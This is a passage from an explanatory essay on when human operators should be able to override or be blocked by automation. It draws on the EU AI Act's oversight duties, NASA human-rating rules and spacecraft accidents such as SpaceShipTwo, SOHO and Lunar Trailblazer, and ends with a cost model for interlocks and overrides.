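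Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can disregard, override or reverse an output, and can halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or something similar. High-risk systems include AI used as a safety component in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of their tendency to trust the system too much.

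These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them. They now start on December 2, 2027, for the uses that the Act lists, such as water and power supply, and on August 2, 2028, for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already regulate (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

In *Bring Buttons Back*, Goedicke, Sirkin and colleagues (2026) propose controls that move by themselves to help operators see when to step in, such as a cover over the emergency stop that opens when a chemical process becomes unstable. They have built early prototypes but have not yet shown that such controls work better.

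A stop button suits an AI system that adjusts a process, because conventional automation can take over and the automatic shutdown remains in place. If the AI itself performs the automatic shutdown, pressing the button removes the plant's protection. Like any other bypass, this requires permission, a time limit, a visible warning and another means of shutting the plant down.

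## Rules for crewed spacecraft: survive one wrong action, allow manual control

A crewed spacecraft, unlike a reactor, often has no command that is nearly always safe. Firing an engine can bring the crew home at one moment and kill them at another. NASA therefore requires both that a wrong command not destroy the spacecraft and that the crew be able to take over from its computers.

### The four clauses

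In *NASA Technical Requirements for Human-Rating*, a standard numbered NASA-STD-8719.29, NASA (2023) sets out what a space system needs before it may carry people on the agency's missions. Four clauses deal most directly with operators:

| Clause | Requirement | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| 4.3.3 | One inadvertent operator action must not cause a catastrophe | Analysis may show a need to survive two or more |
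| 4.3.4 | The same must hold after any single system failure | Protection may weaken after the failure, but must still cover one action |
| 4.4.2 | The crew can override high-level automation, such as an automatic abort or change of mode | Only when the change to manual control would not itself be catastrophic |
| 4.5.1 | The crew can control the spacecraft's path and orientation by hand | Not in early ascent, if manual control would bring no benefit |

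A catastrophe here means the death or permanent disability of someone aboard, or the loss of a major part of the craft that could lead to either. Operator error includes wrong commands from a control centre on Earth.

Suppose firing an engine at the wrong time would destroy a spacecraft. Designers can put barriers in series between the operator and the engine, such as an arming switch, a firing switch and an interlock. A stray press fires the engine if there is only one barrier, or if there are two and the other has already failed open. Meeting 4.3.4 this way therefore takes three barriers.

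Each barrier can also stick shut when the crew needs to fire the engine. If each does so once in 1,000 attempts, a chain of three barriers will block about 3 in 1,000 needed firings. Adding a second, independent chain reduces that to about 9 in a million but brings the total to six barriers. The extra hardware adds weight and complexity, which NASA warns can make the whole system less safe.

### What counts as manual control

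Under 4.5.1, the crew must be able to fly any path that the flight control system can produce. A screen that lets them choose between landing sites picked by the computer does not qualify. At a minimum, they must be able to bypass the guidance software, which decides where to go, and give commands directly to the flight control system, which carries them out. NASA considers a separate flight control system more robust, since a fault in a shared one could disable both automated and manual control. The wording seems to allow hard limits inside the flight control system, because those limits would help determine which paths it can produce.

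The exception covers roughly the first 100,000 feet of the climb. A rocket has to follow a narrow path there to avoid breaking up or overheating, and the crew can usually find that path only by following the computer. According to a NASA presentation, *NASA's Human Rating Requirements*, the Saturn rockets and the space shuttle all let their crews steer during launch, but no crew had ever done so. Shuttle flight rules prohibited it for the first 90 seconds.

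The clauses also constrain each other. Somebody could press a switch that gives the crew control by accident, so under 4.3.3 a single press must not be catastrophic. Launch aborts, which pull the crew away from a failing rocket, show how the clauses work together. The computers must start an abort automatically when they detect an impending catastrophic failure, because people may be too slow. The crew and mission control can also start one, since they will probably have more data than the automatic system. The crew can stop an automatic abort if the change to manual control is safe, but the designers must determine beforehand when it is safe.

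### Deliberate actions that are wrong

A crew that misreads its displays and cancels a justified abort has acted deliberately, as the operators at Three Mile Island did when they cut back the cooling water. The standard does not define "inadvertent", but on an ordinary reading of the word, 4.3.3 does not require the spacecraft to survive such a mistake.

NASA deliberately narrowed its rules from human errors in general to inadvertent actions. The 2003 rules required spacecraft to survive any two human errors, including omissions. According to *NASA's Human Rating Requirements*, the Crew Office objected that parts of this approach had been "over-bearing" on the International Space Station and had done little for safety. It argued that inadvertent actions caused more of the trouble, and that guarding against other errors made systems more complicated and created new opportunities for error.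 The 2005 version covered two inadvertent actions, and the 2008 version reduced the minimum to one.

There is a good case for the narrower rule, since a spacecraft that blocked every potentially disastrous decision would leave little of the authority that 4.4.2 and 4.5.1 provide. But it is not clear whether "inadvertent" covers an action that an operator intends but performs at the wrong moment, which is the kind of error that destroyed SpaceShipTwo. NASA's definition of human error does include such actions, since it covers a failure to carry out a prescribed action within limits of "accuracy, sequence, or time".

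### SpaceShipTwo

Scaled Composites, an American aircraft developer, built SpaceShipTwo to carry Virgin Galactic's passengers on short trips into space. It was a private vehicle flying under an FAA permit, so NASA's rules did not apply.

A carrier aircraft released the rocket at about 46,000 feet, and the rocket then climbed under its own power. For the fall back to Earth, the crew raised the feather, made up of the rear part of the wing and two tail booms, which pivoted up 60 degrees to increase drag and keep the craft stable. One handle unlocked the feather, and another raised it.

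The crew did not need the feather until the top of the climb, but they had to unlock it on the way up so that, if the locks jammed, they would have time to shut down the rocket motor and glide home. Past Mach 1.8 (1.8 times the speed of sound), the craft would climb so high that returning with the feather down would be much more dangerous. Unlocking too early was also dangerous, because between about Mach 0.8 and 1.0 air pushed the tail upwards, and without the locks the feather's actuators might not be strong enough to hold it down. At higher speeds the air pushed the tail down. For the flight on October 31, 2014, the copilot was to unlock the feather at Mach 1.4.

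He unlocked it at Mach 0.82, less than 10 seconds after release. In later simulator tests, the craft took 23 to 26 seconds to reach Mach 1.4. About a second after the locks opened, the feather began to rise by itself, and within another two seconds the craft was breaking up. The copilot died. The pilot was thrown clear, still strapped to his seat, and survived with serious injuries because his parachute opened automatically.

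The NTSB found that the copilot was working from memory under time pressure, with vibration and acceleration he had not felt since a flight 18 months earlier. A caution would appear if the feather was still locked at Mach 1.5, which the craft reached 2.7 seconds after Mach 1.4. Four days before the accident, he had unlocked the feather late in the simulator and received that caution. Investigators found no record of him unlocking it early in training, but the simulator would not have shown him the result if he had. He may therefore have learned in practice to worry much more about unlocking late than early.

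The lock handle had a gate, so the copilot had to move it sideways before pulling it down. Like the gate on a Boeing 787's fuel switches, this only protected against someone bumping the handle by accident. Nothing in the design blocked the command below Mach 1.4.

### An analysis that assumed correct pilots

Scaled Composites knew that the feather would destroy the craft if it rose during the climb. In its safety analysis, the company calculated the chance of this as less than one in a million per flight, because both of the feather's actuation systems would have to fail. It assumed that the pilots would unlock the feather at the right time, and considered pilot error only as a bad response to some other failure.

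If that assumption were wrong and a trained copilot unlocked the feather too early on one flight in 1,000, the risk would be about 1,000 times the company's limit, however reliable the actuators were. An interlock that failed once in 1,000 attempts, independently of the copilot's errors, would bring the risk back to about one in a million. Training alone would have to make the copilot 1,000 times more reliable to achieve the same result.

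FAA rules required the company to identify hazards from human error. The agency granted a permit in 2012 and renewed it in 2013, then reexamined the company's analysis and found that it did not comply. FAA reviewers recommended that the company either supply more information or ask for a waiver. Instead, FAA managers issued a waiver in July 2013 that the company had not requested, and two more in 2014. They reasoned that the test flights posed no danger to the public, whose safety was the agency's responsibility. The FAA was right in the narrow sense that the accident hurt nobody on the ground, but the waivers had deprived the crew of a check on the design.

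The waiver also relied on safeguards that were weaker than described. It cited pilot training in a simulator running at 1.4 times normal speed, but pilots said the simulator ran at that speed only sometimes. It also cited two chase planes that could warn the crew of visible damage, but the accident flight had only one, which could not fly above 16,000 feet, some 30,000 feet below the point of release. The NTSB objected that the FAA had excused the company from analysing human error partly because the company trained its pilots to avoid it.

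The board found that the probable cause was the company's failure to protect against a single human error with catastrophic results. That failure "set the stage" for the copilot's action. According to AVweb's *NTSB Blames “Single-Point Error” In Spaceship Two Crash*, board members debated whether to include his action in the cause, and added it after a half-hour break. Including it makes sense as a description of events, but blaming the copilot alone would have left the next crew with the same unprotected handle.

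### What a human error analysis would have asked

The human error analysis that NASA requires must also verify that a spacecraft meets 4.3.3. Hobbs and colleagues describe one way to do it, in seven steps:

1. Assemble a team that includes a human factors specialist and people who have done similar work.
2. List the functions whose loss could be catastrophic, and the tasks they depend on.
3. Break those tasks into actions, decisions and the information that people need for them.
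4. Note conditions that make errors more likely, such as fatigue or vibration.
5. List the errors that could cause a catastrophe.
6. Look for features of the design that invite those errors.
7. Choose remedies and test whether they work.

Most tasks drop out at step 2, since nobody can examine every contact between a person and a spacecraft. At step 5, the team goes through a list of guide words, such as "too early", "omission" and "wrong direction", and asks what would happen in each case. The feather makes a good example:

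| Guide word | Error | Protection on SpaceShipTwo |
|---|---|---|
| Too early | Unlocking below Mach 1.4 | Gate on the handle, training and a written speed; no interlock |
| Too late | Unlocking after Mach 1.5 | Caution message and warning light |
| Omission | Not unlocking at all | The same caution, with time to abort before Mach 1.8 |
| Reversal | Pulling the feather handle before unlocking | The handle cannot move until the locks are released |
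| Too early | Relocking before the feather is fully down | A message shows when locking is safe |

The company had built protection into the system for every row except the first. It had programmed a message to show when the crew could safely relock the feather, but none to show when they could safely unlock it. A team using the guide words must consider that a pilot might act early, even if no one can explain why. Engineers who trust their pilots therefore cannot choose to leave that possibility out.

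Such an analysis still depends on what the team can imagine. Astronauts on the International Space Station damaged a flexible hose near a window by using it as a handhold, and the resulting air leak took two weeks to find. No list of assigned tasks would have included holding that hose, so Hobbs and colleagues advise teams to consider foreseeable misuse as well as planned work.

### An interlock with its own way out

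After the accident, Virgin Galactic took over the test programme and fitted the next SpaceShipTwo with an electromechanical device that blocks the feather locks during critical parts of the flight. It also added a warning to the pilots' handbook and a procedure in which one pilot calls for each safety-critical action and the other responds.

The new device could itself block a needed command by holding the locks shut after Mach 1.4, leaving the crew unable to prepare the feather for the fall. The designers therefore made it fail in the position that lets the handle move. The crew can also override it electrically or mechanically, using movements that the NTSB describes as "distinct and separate" from those that normally work the handle.

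If the craft kept accelerating as it did between Mach 1.4 and 1.5, the crew would also have about eight seconds after the caution to use the override or shut down the motor. A false block would then mean losing the flight, whereas unlocking early can kill the crew.

The device's failure position is harder to judge. A device that fails open leaves the crew where they were in 2014, when one early movement could lead to disaster. Under NASA's standard, the device would satisfy 4.3.3 if early unlocking counts as inadvertent, but it would not satisfy 4.3.4 on its own. The second pilot's response adds a check, but it relies on people following a procedure. A test before each release could reveal a failed device while the craft is still attached to its carrier.

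Another option would be to unlock the feather in a calmer part of the flight. Pilots of the earlier SpaceShipOne unlocked the feather just before raising it. That avoided a task in the busiest seconds of the climb, but they would have discovered a jammed lock only when it was too late to abort.

### Vostok 1 and Apollo 8

Designers had faced the same choice since the beginning of crewed spaceflight. Automatic systems flew Vostok 1 when Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space on April 12, 1961. Soviet specialists did not know whether weightlessness would leave a pilot confused or irrational, so they locked the manual controls behind a three-digit code. They put the code in a sealed envelope in the cabin for Gagarin to open if the automatic systems failed.

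The code lock on Gagarin's manual controls tested the pilot, whereas most interlocks test the machine. A pilot who could open an envelope and enter three digits was presumably fit to fly. The lock would also have stopped an accidental movement of the controls, but not a mistake by a clear-headed pilot. Its weakness was the time needed to unlock the controls in an emergency. Gagarin never needed the code, but several people had told it to him before launch, which suggests that they worried more about locking out a capable pilot than about giving control to a confused one.

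The Apollo programme put more trust in its astronauts. Margaret Hamilton led the team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that wrote the spacecraft's onboard software. Her young daughter once crashed a simulator by selecting P01, a prelaunch program, during a simulated flight. Hamilton wanted to add code that would refuse P01 in flight. She later recalled being told that astronauts were too well trained to make that mistake, so the programmers settled for a note telling crews not to select P01.

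In December 1968, on the way back from the Moon, Jim Lovell of Apollo 8 accidentally selected P01. The computer began to act as though the spacecraft were still on the launch pad and lost its record of which way the craft was pointing. Lovell had to sight on stars to restore it. Hamilton said she was allowed to add the guard after that.

Refusing the guard was a poor decision even without hindsight. A crew in flight has no use for a pre-launch program, so the guard was very unlikely to block a command they needed. The best argument against the guard was that the computer had little memory and every extra check needed testing. The Crew Office later made a similar complaint about complexity. Lovell's recovery, however, depended on broad access to the computer. Restricting the crew to a few approved commands might have prevented the error, but it could also have made other errors impossible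 to repair in flight.

### Manual flying on Starliner and Orion

Crews still use manual control on spacecraft that normally fly themselves. On June 6, 2024, Boeing's Starliner capsule was approaching the International Space Station on its first flight with a crew. During the approach, the flight software shut off five of the capsule's 28 small manoeuvring thrusters because they were not producing the expected thrust. Butch Wilmore, the commander, flew part of the approach by hand. He later said that the thruster failures had left him without full control of the capsule's movement.

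Mission control had him release the controls while it restarted thrusters. Four of the five recovered, and the automatic system completed the docking. Manual flying helped hold the capsule in position, but it could not replace the missing thrust. The crew also needed people on the ground who could override the software and turn the thrusters back on. In February 2026 NASA classed the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, although nobody was hurt.

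The Artemis II crew tested manual control under calmer conditions in 2026. After their Orion capsule separated from the rocket's upper stage, they flew it by hand around the stage, using the stage as a target, to judge how well the capsule handled. Bayt (2024), in *Crewed Deep Space Systems Human Rating Certification Requirements and Standards*, says that Orion still falls under NASA's older human-rating rules. The 2023 standard copied its technical requirements unchanged from those rules.

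The rules require a spacecraft to handle well under manual control. Test pilots rate handling from 1 (best) to 10 on the Cooper-Harper scale, and the spacecraft must score 3 or lower. But NASA applies this requirement only while no failure has degraded the flight controls, and says worse handling may be acceptable afterwards. A crew is most likely to need manual control after something has failed, so a good score in a planned test is only partial evidence that they could fly the spacecraft in an emergency.

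## Commands sent to distant spacecraft and recovery from wrong ones

Controllers can't fly a distant spacecraft by hand because signals take too long to reach it. In the summer of 2025, a radio signal took 11 minutes to reach Juice, a European Space Agency (ESA) probe bound for Jupiter, and a signal to Voyager 2 takes more than 18 hours. By the time controllers see the effect of a wrong command, the spacecraft has been acting on it for at least as long as the signal takes to reach Earth. Controllers still can't do without dangerous commands, because commands are their only means of repair. Designers therefore use a third way of limiting damage, in addition to restriction and override. The spacecraft accepts the command but can later return to a state in which people can correct the mistake.

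### From writing to execution

Controllers usually send a prepared list of commands, called a sequence. It passes through six stages, and each can catch a different kind of error.

| Stage | What happens | Error it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | Engineers assemble the sequence from stored procedures, and software checks its format | A misspelled or incomplete command |
| Simulation | A computer model of the spacecraft runs the sequence | A valid command with an unwanted effect, if the model matches the spacecraft |
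| Review | Someone who did not write the sequence reads it | A missing step or a false assumption |
| Transmission | A code sent with each message lets the spacecraft detect corruption | Damage from radio noise |
| Onboard checks | The computer compares the command with set limits and the craft's present state | A command that is dangerous at that moment |
| Execution | Controllers compare the data sent back with what they expected | An error that shows only in its effects |

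The code used in transmission does not protect against a wrong command that arrives intact. Onboard checks, including interlocks and arm-and-execute commands, are the last chance to reject it.

The whole process normally takes weeks. For Juice to observe the interstellar comet 3I/ATLAS in November 2025, its team had to finish planning by the end of September and send the commands by mid-October, according to ESA's *A rare encounter*. To save time, they skipped the science operations centre, which usually helps with calibration and data processing. Leaving out that stage was fairly harmless, but controllers in a hurry have also skipped stages that would have saved a spacecraft.

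### Turning away from the Sun or the Earth

The worst command is one that leaves the spacecraft unable to receive a correction. If a spacecraft turns its solar panels away from the Sun, its batteries drain and its receiver stops working. If it turns its antenna away from the Earth, it may still have power but cannot receive commands.

Controllers lost contact with the Soviet probe Phobos 1 on its way to Mars after sending it an upload with one wrong character on August 29, 1988. According to The Space Review's *Planetary orbit insertion failures (part 2)*, the error switched off the attitude control system, which keeps the craft pointed in the right direction. Engineers needed that command only for tests on the ground, but nothing in the flight software blocked it. The batteries drained, and controllers did not discover the error until the probe missed a scheduled contact on September 2.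 The Los Angeles Times' *Solar Study Plan Hindered as Soviet Spacecraft Phobos 1 Loses Contact* reported that the antenna had apparently also turned away from Earth.

An interlock against that command in flight would almost never have blocked a correct one, much like the guard that Margaret Hamilton wanted for Apollo. Phobos 1 would also have failed NASA's current requirement for crewed spacecraft that a single inadvertent action must not cause a catastrophe.

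Voyager 2 survived a similar error. On July 21, 2023, a series of planned commands accidentally pointed its antenna 2 degrees away from the Earth, according to *NASA Mission Update* (2023) from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which manages the mission. The craft was 12.3 billion miles away, so the centre of its radio beam missed the Earth by about 430 million miles. Voyager 2 could not send data to the Earth or receive ordinary commands.

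Voyager 2 resets its orientation several times a year to keep its antenna pointed at Earth. The next reset was due on October 15, 86 days after the error. The craft could wait that long because it runs on the heat of decaying plutonium and has no solar panels that need to face the Sun.

The team tried to restore contact without waiting for the scheduled reset. On August 1, several antennas together picked up a faint signal, showing that the craft was still operating. A station in Canberra then sent what JPL called a "shout", a command strong enough to get through despite the bad pointing. Controllers had to wait 37 hours to learn whether it had worked. Full contact resumed on August 4, 72 days before the reset was due. If the shout had failed, the craft would still have had the reset, which did not depend on anyone noticing or understanding the error.

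### Commands that damage safe mode

Most spacecraft also have a safe mode, which they enter automatically after a fault. The craft stops its scientific work, turns off nonessential equipment, points its solar panels at the Sun and waits for commands. In this mode, Juice spins so that its antenna sweeps across the Earth once an hour, according to Universe Today's *The ESA Restores Communications with JUICE at Venus*.

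Safe mode relies on equipment and stored settings that a spacecraft may not otherwise use for months. A wrong command can disable these without any visible effect until a fault occurs.

In the final report of their joint investigation into an incident with SOHO, a solar observatory they operated, NASA/ESA (1998) found nothing wrong with the spacecraft itself and blamed errors on the ground. SOHO had three gyroscopes to measure its roll. Gyro A guided it in safe mode, gyro B detected excessive roll, and gyro C served the main computer. To reduce wear, someone had changed a stored procedure so that it could turn off gyro A after a calibration, but had left out the command that would let gyro A restart when it was needed for safe mode.

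The changed procedure kept its old name, so a list of procedures would not have shown the change. The team tested the change on a simulator, but nobody independent reviewed it. The simulator lacked some software changes controllers had made on the spacecraft since launch.

The loss took about five and a half hours:

1. On June 24, 1998, an error in another procedure left gyro B reading 20 times the true roll rate. This false alarm put SOHO into safe mode with gyro A turned off.
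2. Controllers corrected gyro B's setting but did not notice that gyro A was off. During the recovery, the computer adjusted gyro A's reading for a small known drift. Since the gyro had stopped, the adjustment itself registered as a roll. In 15 minutes it added up to about 0.15 degrees, and the thrusters fired to correct a roll that did not exist.
3. The thrusters made SOHO spin, and gyro B correctly triggered safe mode again. Gyro A showed no roll, so the controllers concluded that gyro B was faulty and turned it off.
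4. They began another recovery. The thrusters spun the craft faster, this time with no roll alarm. SOHO tilted more than 5 degrees from the Sun and entered safe mode a third time, but without a working gyro A the system could not steady it. Contact ended early on June 25.

Checking gyro A's status at any time in those hours would have prevented the loss. SOHO had stored its last three sets of readings from before each emergency, and the operators' script required them to examine these before going further. *Human Factors Considerations in Satellite Operations Human-Computer Interaction Technologies* (Heinrich, McAndrew and Pretty, 2021) describes the same sequence for satellites in general, in which operators confirm that the automatic protection has worked and then look for the cause.

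SOHO's designers built its safe mode to hold for at least 48 hours so that people would have time to think. The controllers started the first recovery after about two hours and the second after 46 minutes. They had a crowded schedule of manoeuvres and scientific work, and a similar shortcut in March had done no lasting harm. By turning off gyro B, they disabled a working protection, as the operators at Three Mile Island had done. The rules called for a formal review before anyone declared such an important part failed, but nobody convened one.

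SOHO survived partly by luck. Soon after the loss, ESA said the craft's motion around the Sun might bring enough light onto its panels within weeks to recharge the batteries. Controllers regained contact, and by December every instrument was working again, according to ESA's *SOHO Recertification Board recommendations* (1998). The roll gyros no longer had a backup.

### Mars Global Surveyor's delayed failure

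NASA's *Mars Global Surveyor (MGS) Spacecraft Loss of Contact* (2007) traces the loss of the orbiter to an update in September 2005, when controllers entered an antenna angle with slightly different precision in the craft's two redundant control systems. The difference had no practical effect, but they found it in a later memory readout. In June 2006, after the craft had orbited Mars for nine years, they sent a correction to the wrong memory addresses. The error removed the limits on how far the solar panels could turn and corrupted the antenna direction that the craft would use in its version of safe mode.

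Nothing happened for five months, until a routine command on November 2 to turn the panels drove one of them against its mechanical stop. The fault protection treated this as a jammed motor and put the craft into an emergency orientation that exposed a battery to the Sun. The battery overheated, and the power software treated the heat as a sign of overcharging and stopped charging it. The other battery could not carry the load alone, and both were probably empty within 12 hours. The bad antenna setting kept controllers from seeing any of this.

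NASA's review board found that the team had followed its procedures, but that the procedures were inadequate to catch the error. Another full memory readout after the June correction might have caught it, since a full readout had revealed the harmless mismatch. Reading back only the addresses just written would not have been enough, because they would have contained exactly the values sent.

| Spacecraft | What controllers sent | Check that missed it | Could it recover unaided? |
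|---|---|---|---|
| Phobos 1 | An upload with one wrong character, which turned off attitude control | Onboard software accepted a ground-test command in flight | No |
| SOHO | Faulty procedures, then an order to turn off a working gyro | No independent review; operators skipped the stored readings | No, but returning sunlight let controllers recover it |
| Mars Global Surveyor | Settings for the wrong memory addresses | Procedures did not catch the wrong addresses | No |
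| Voyager 2 | Commands that turned the antenna 2 degrees off target | JPL's announcement does not say | Yes, at its next scheduled reset |

SOHO would have benefited from a narrow restriction in its onboard computer that blocked any command to turn off gyro A unless the automatic restart was enabled. This interlock would hardly ever have blocked a command that controllers needed, because they could enable the restart and still save wear on the gyro. Checks on safe mode's own settings also deserve priority, because controllers seldom need to change those settings and an error in them can disable the recovery from every other error.

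### A safe mode that faced the wrong way

Lunar Trailblazer, a small NASA probe built to map water on the Moon, launched on February 26, 2025, and stopped communicating the next day. A review board convened by NASA found that most of the fatal errors were already in the software and stored sequences at launch (Melito, 2025, *Lunar Trailblazer Anomaly Review Board Report*). A wrong sign in the values that safe mode used to aim the solar panels turned them away from the Sun. NPR (2026), which obtained the report, says they were off by 180 degrees and puts the mission's cost at $72 million.

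A second setting made this much worse. The limit for detecting excess voltage was too low, so the craft repeatedly responded to false alarms, and the response could reset its systems. Controllers found the pointing error and turned the panels the right way, but they did not change the values in permanent memory, so each reset restored the wrong ones.

The controllers could detect the probe's radio signal for four hours. They had prepared commands to turn the panels and correct both settings, but the radio had restarted in the wrong configuration and could not accept them. Its third restart put it in the right configuration, but within five minutes the battery was too low to run it.

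Resetting a computer undoes recent commands, whether right or wrong, and helps only if the stored settings are better than the current ones. On Lunar Trailblazer, the resets kept cancelling the operators' correction, which had the same effect as wrongly blocking a correct command. The board thought the team could have recovered from any one of the faults alone, given enough time.

The builders had missed chances to catch both wrong settings. A specialist corrected the voltage limit before launch, but the new value never reached the flight software. An earlier test showed that the two panels turned in opposite directions, and engineers closed the issue with a note that the software allowed for it. They never ran a complete pointing test with the final software. Safe mode needs such a test more than most functions do, because its first real use in flight may come when the battery is already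 draining.

Wrong commands do not explain every recent failure of this kind. NASA (2026) reported in June that its Mars orbiter MAVEN, last heard from on December 6, 2025, had been in safe mode but spinning unusually fast, and that its batteries had drained. The agency had not published a cause by late October, according to Exame's *Nasa depende de sondas de até 25 anos para explorar Marte* (2026). In February 2026, ESA's Coronagraph spacecraft lost its orientation and failed to enter safe mode. Controllers reached it again weeks later, according to IET's *ESA regains contact with sun observing spacecraft after month long radio blackout*.

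### A clock that starts a search for contact

Safe mode starts when the spacecraft detects a fault, but a craft with a failed receiver or a misdirected antenna may not detect one. A command-loss timer covers this case by restarting each time a command arrives from the ground. If the timer runs out, the craft responds as if the problem were on board, and may restart its computer, switch to a backup receiver or turn to find the Earth.

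A command-loss timer should be long enough not to go off during planned silences, but if it is too long, the batteries may run out first. A three-day timer could not have saved Mars Global Surveyor, which probably had power for only 12 hours.

NASA's twin STEREO solar observatories had timers that restarted them after three days without contact, and controllers could not change that setting. Each craft was going to spend more than three months behind the Sun, out of contact, and would therefore restart about 30 times. NASA tested this beforehand by deliberately not contacting the craft. The timer on STEREO-B ran out on October 1, 2014, and reset the craft as expected (NASA, 2014). Controllers then lost contact and did not detect its signal again until August 21, 2016 (SpaceNews, 2016). Restarting a craft is a risk even when the timer works as designed, and STEREO-B had been in contact when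 the test began.

People can sometimes act sooner than the timer. When Juice lost contact with Earth in July 2025 because of a software timing fault, its next automatic reset was 14 days away, and waiting would have delayed preparations for a flyby of Venus. ESA's *Juice team resolves anomaly on approach to Venus* describes how controllers instead sent commands blind towards Juice's expected position, hoping that a backup antenna would pick them up. They had to wait 22 minutes to learn whether each attempt had worked, and they restored contact after about 20 hours of work. As with Voyager 2, trying put nothing at risk, because the automatic reset would still have happened if the commands had failed.

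Automatic recovery is most dangerous during a manoeuvre that the craft cannot repeat. A probe arriving at a planet must fire its engine long enough for the planet's gravity to capture it, and if safe mode stops the engine, the probe flies past. In 1971 the navigation system of the Soviet probe Mars 3 miscalculated the change in speed and shut off the engine about 26 seconds early in a three-minute burn. According to The Space Review, Mars 3 entered an orbit lasting almost 13 days instead of 25 hours, and it would have missed orbit altogether if the burn had been seven seconds shorter. No recovery mode was involved, but a needless switch to safe mode would have had the same effect.

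Before an engine burn that must not be interrupted, controllers disable some automatic recoveries or program the craft to switch to backup equipment and continue. During the burn, the craft continues through faults that would normally stop it, which is sensible when stopping would lose the mission anyway. Like a bypass in a chemical plant, the change needs a time limit. It is safest to restore the protection in the same command sequence that removes it, so that the craft does not depend on a later message from Earth.

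## Calculating when the operator should have the last word

Whether to restrict a command, and whether to let the operator override the restriction, depends on how often operators are wrong, how much harm a wrong command does if it takes effect, and how much harm results if the system refuses a right one. A simple model combines these quantities by assigning a numerical value to each harm.

### The cost of each design

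Take one kind of command in the conditions where a restriction would apply, such as pulling a spoiler lever while the sensors register the aircraft as airborne. The model uses five quantities:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| q | Chance that such a command is wrong |
| L | Loss if a wrong command takes effect |
| K | Loss if the system refuses a right command |
| m | Share of wrong commands that the restriction lets through |
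| f | Share of right commands that it refuses |

Without the restriction, the average loss per command is qL. With it, the average loss is qmL + (1 − q)fK. The restriction therefore pays when:

q(1 − m)L > (1 − q)fK

The left side is the harm that the restriction prevents, and the right side is the harm that its false blocks cause.

An override adds two more quantities. Operators push through a share r of the right commands that the system has refused, and a share w of the wrong ones. The override pays when:

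(1 − q)frK > q(1 − m)wL

Suppose that 80 percent of such commands are wrong, that both losses equal 1, and that the restriction refuses them all, so m is 0 and f is 1. Suppose also that operators override the refusal for 70 percent of the right commands.

| Design | Loss from wrong commands | Loss from false blocks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Restriction without override | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
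| Restriction with override, w = 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| Restriction with override, w = 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.30 |

The override reduces damage by 0.14 by letting through correct commands that would otherwise be blocked. This makes it worthwhile if operators also force through a tenth of the wrong commands, which adds 0.08, but not if they force through three-tenths, which adds 0.24.

Rearranging the condition shows how well operators have to tell the two apart:

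r ÷ w > q(1 − m)L ÷ [(1 − q)fK]

The right side is the restriction's benefit divided by the harm it does, which is 4 in this example. Allowing an override therefore improves on the restriction only if operators are more than four times as likely to push through a correct command as a wrong one. The higher this ratio is, the better operators must be at telling correct commands from wrong ones.

Whether to allow an override depends largely on whether the errors are slips or mistakes, since operators are much less likely to override a refusal when the command was a slip. Suppose they never do so for slips, but do so as often for mistakes as for right commands. The override in this example then does more good than harm only if mistakes make up less than a quarter of the wrong commands the system refuses.

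Rough estimates of harm are often enough to choose a design. In the earlier example of an interlock that faces 1,000 commands, 10 of them wrong, including an override is best if a wrong command does between about a sixth and three times as much harm as a false block. If a wrong command does more harm than that, the interlock should have no override, and if it does less, there should be no interlock. A designer who knows only that a wrong command would do at least ten times as much harm as a false block can therefore choose the interlock without an override.

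Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000) published a forerunner of this model in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*. It compares a person with a machine at detecting failures, based on how often each misses failures or raises false alarms, how likely a failure is, and how good or bad each result would be. They also discuss criteria other than the average result. For example, a company that a single disaster would ruin might reasonably care more about the worst outcome.

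### Letting the machine take over

Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, argues that settling who should have authority requires numbers, and gives the crash near Cali as an example where the machine should have had it. The crew had extended the speed brakes, panels that slow an aircraft, to descend. When the ground warning sounded, they applied full thrust but left the brakes out. Inagaki finds it hard to imagine a situation that calls for full thrust and speed brakes at once. In the model, this means q is close to 1, so automatic retraction of the brakes would almost never have been wrong, and Inagaki thinks it could have prevented the crash.

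Authority also comes in degrees. Inagaki describes a ten-level scale. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion only if the person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person vetoes it within a set time. The person has the last word at both levels, but if they aren't paying attention, the computer acts only at level 6.

In *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, Inagaki and Sheridan (2012) use probability to challenge the principle that people must always have final authority. They consider a driver who fails to brake when the car ahead slows sharply, and another who starts to change lanes in front of a faster car.

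When the driver fails to brake, a warning prevents the accident only if three things happen:

chance of prevention = P(computer detects the danger) × P(computer detects that the driver is not braking) × P(driver responds in time)

Automatic braking does not depend on the last factor. If the three chances are 0.95, 0.99 and 0.7, a warning prevents 66 percent of these accidents and automatic braking prevents 94 percent.

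In the lane change, the computer has to detect both the driver's intention and the approaching car. If it does, making the steering unresponsive prevents the accident, while a warning or a stiffer wheel works only if the driver gives up the manoeuvre. All three are equally likely to act against a safe lane change, but only unresponsive steering stops the driver from completing it.

Inagaki and Sheridan conclude that machines must sometimes take control without the operator's approval, but their formulas show only that automatic action prevents at least as many accidents as a warning. It does so because it has one fewer way to fail, regardless of how often the computer raises false alarms. To show that automatic action does less harm overall, they would also need values for how common dangerous lane changes are and how much harm comes from blocking a safe one, and they give neither.

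The argument for letting the system act by itself is strongest for emergency braking. The driver may have no time to respond to a warning, and a computer can easily tell whether someone is pressing the brake. Before a lane change, the computer has to infer the driver's intention, for instance from glances at the mirror. Waiting longer gives it better evidence but leaves the driver less time to react, so a system that waits for certainty usually has to act by itself.

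Drivers may also object. In simulator experiments by Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai, drivers readily accepted automatic braking but did not fully accept steering that blocked a lane change, even though the computer never misjudged the traffic or the driver and blocking prevented more accidents than a warning. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people accept a machine that does what they have failed to do but resist one that stops them from doing what they want. They would let the driver take control back, as a stiff steering wheel does. The evidence is mixed, since drivers in a later experiment by Itoh and Inagaki found blocked steering as acceptable as a warning.

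### Cases that nobody foresaw

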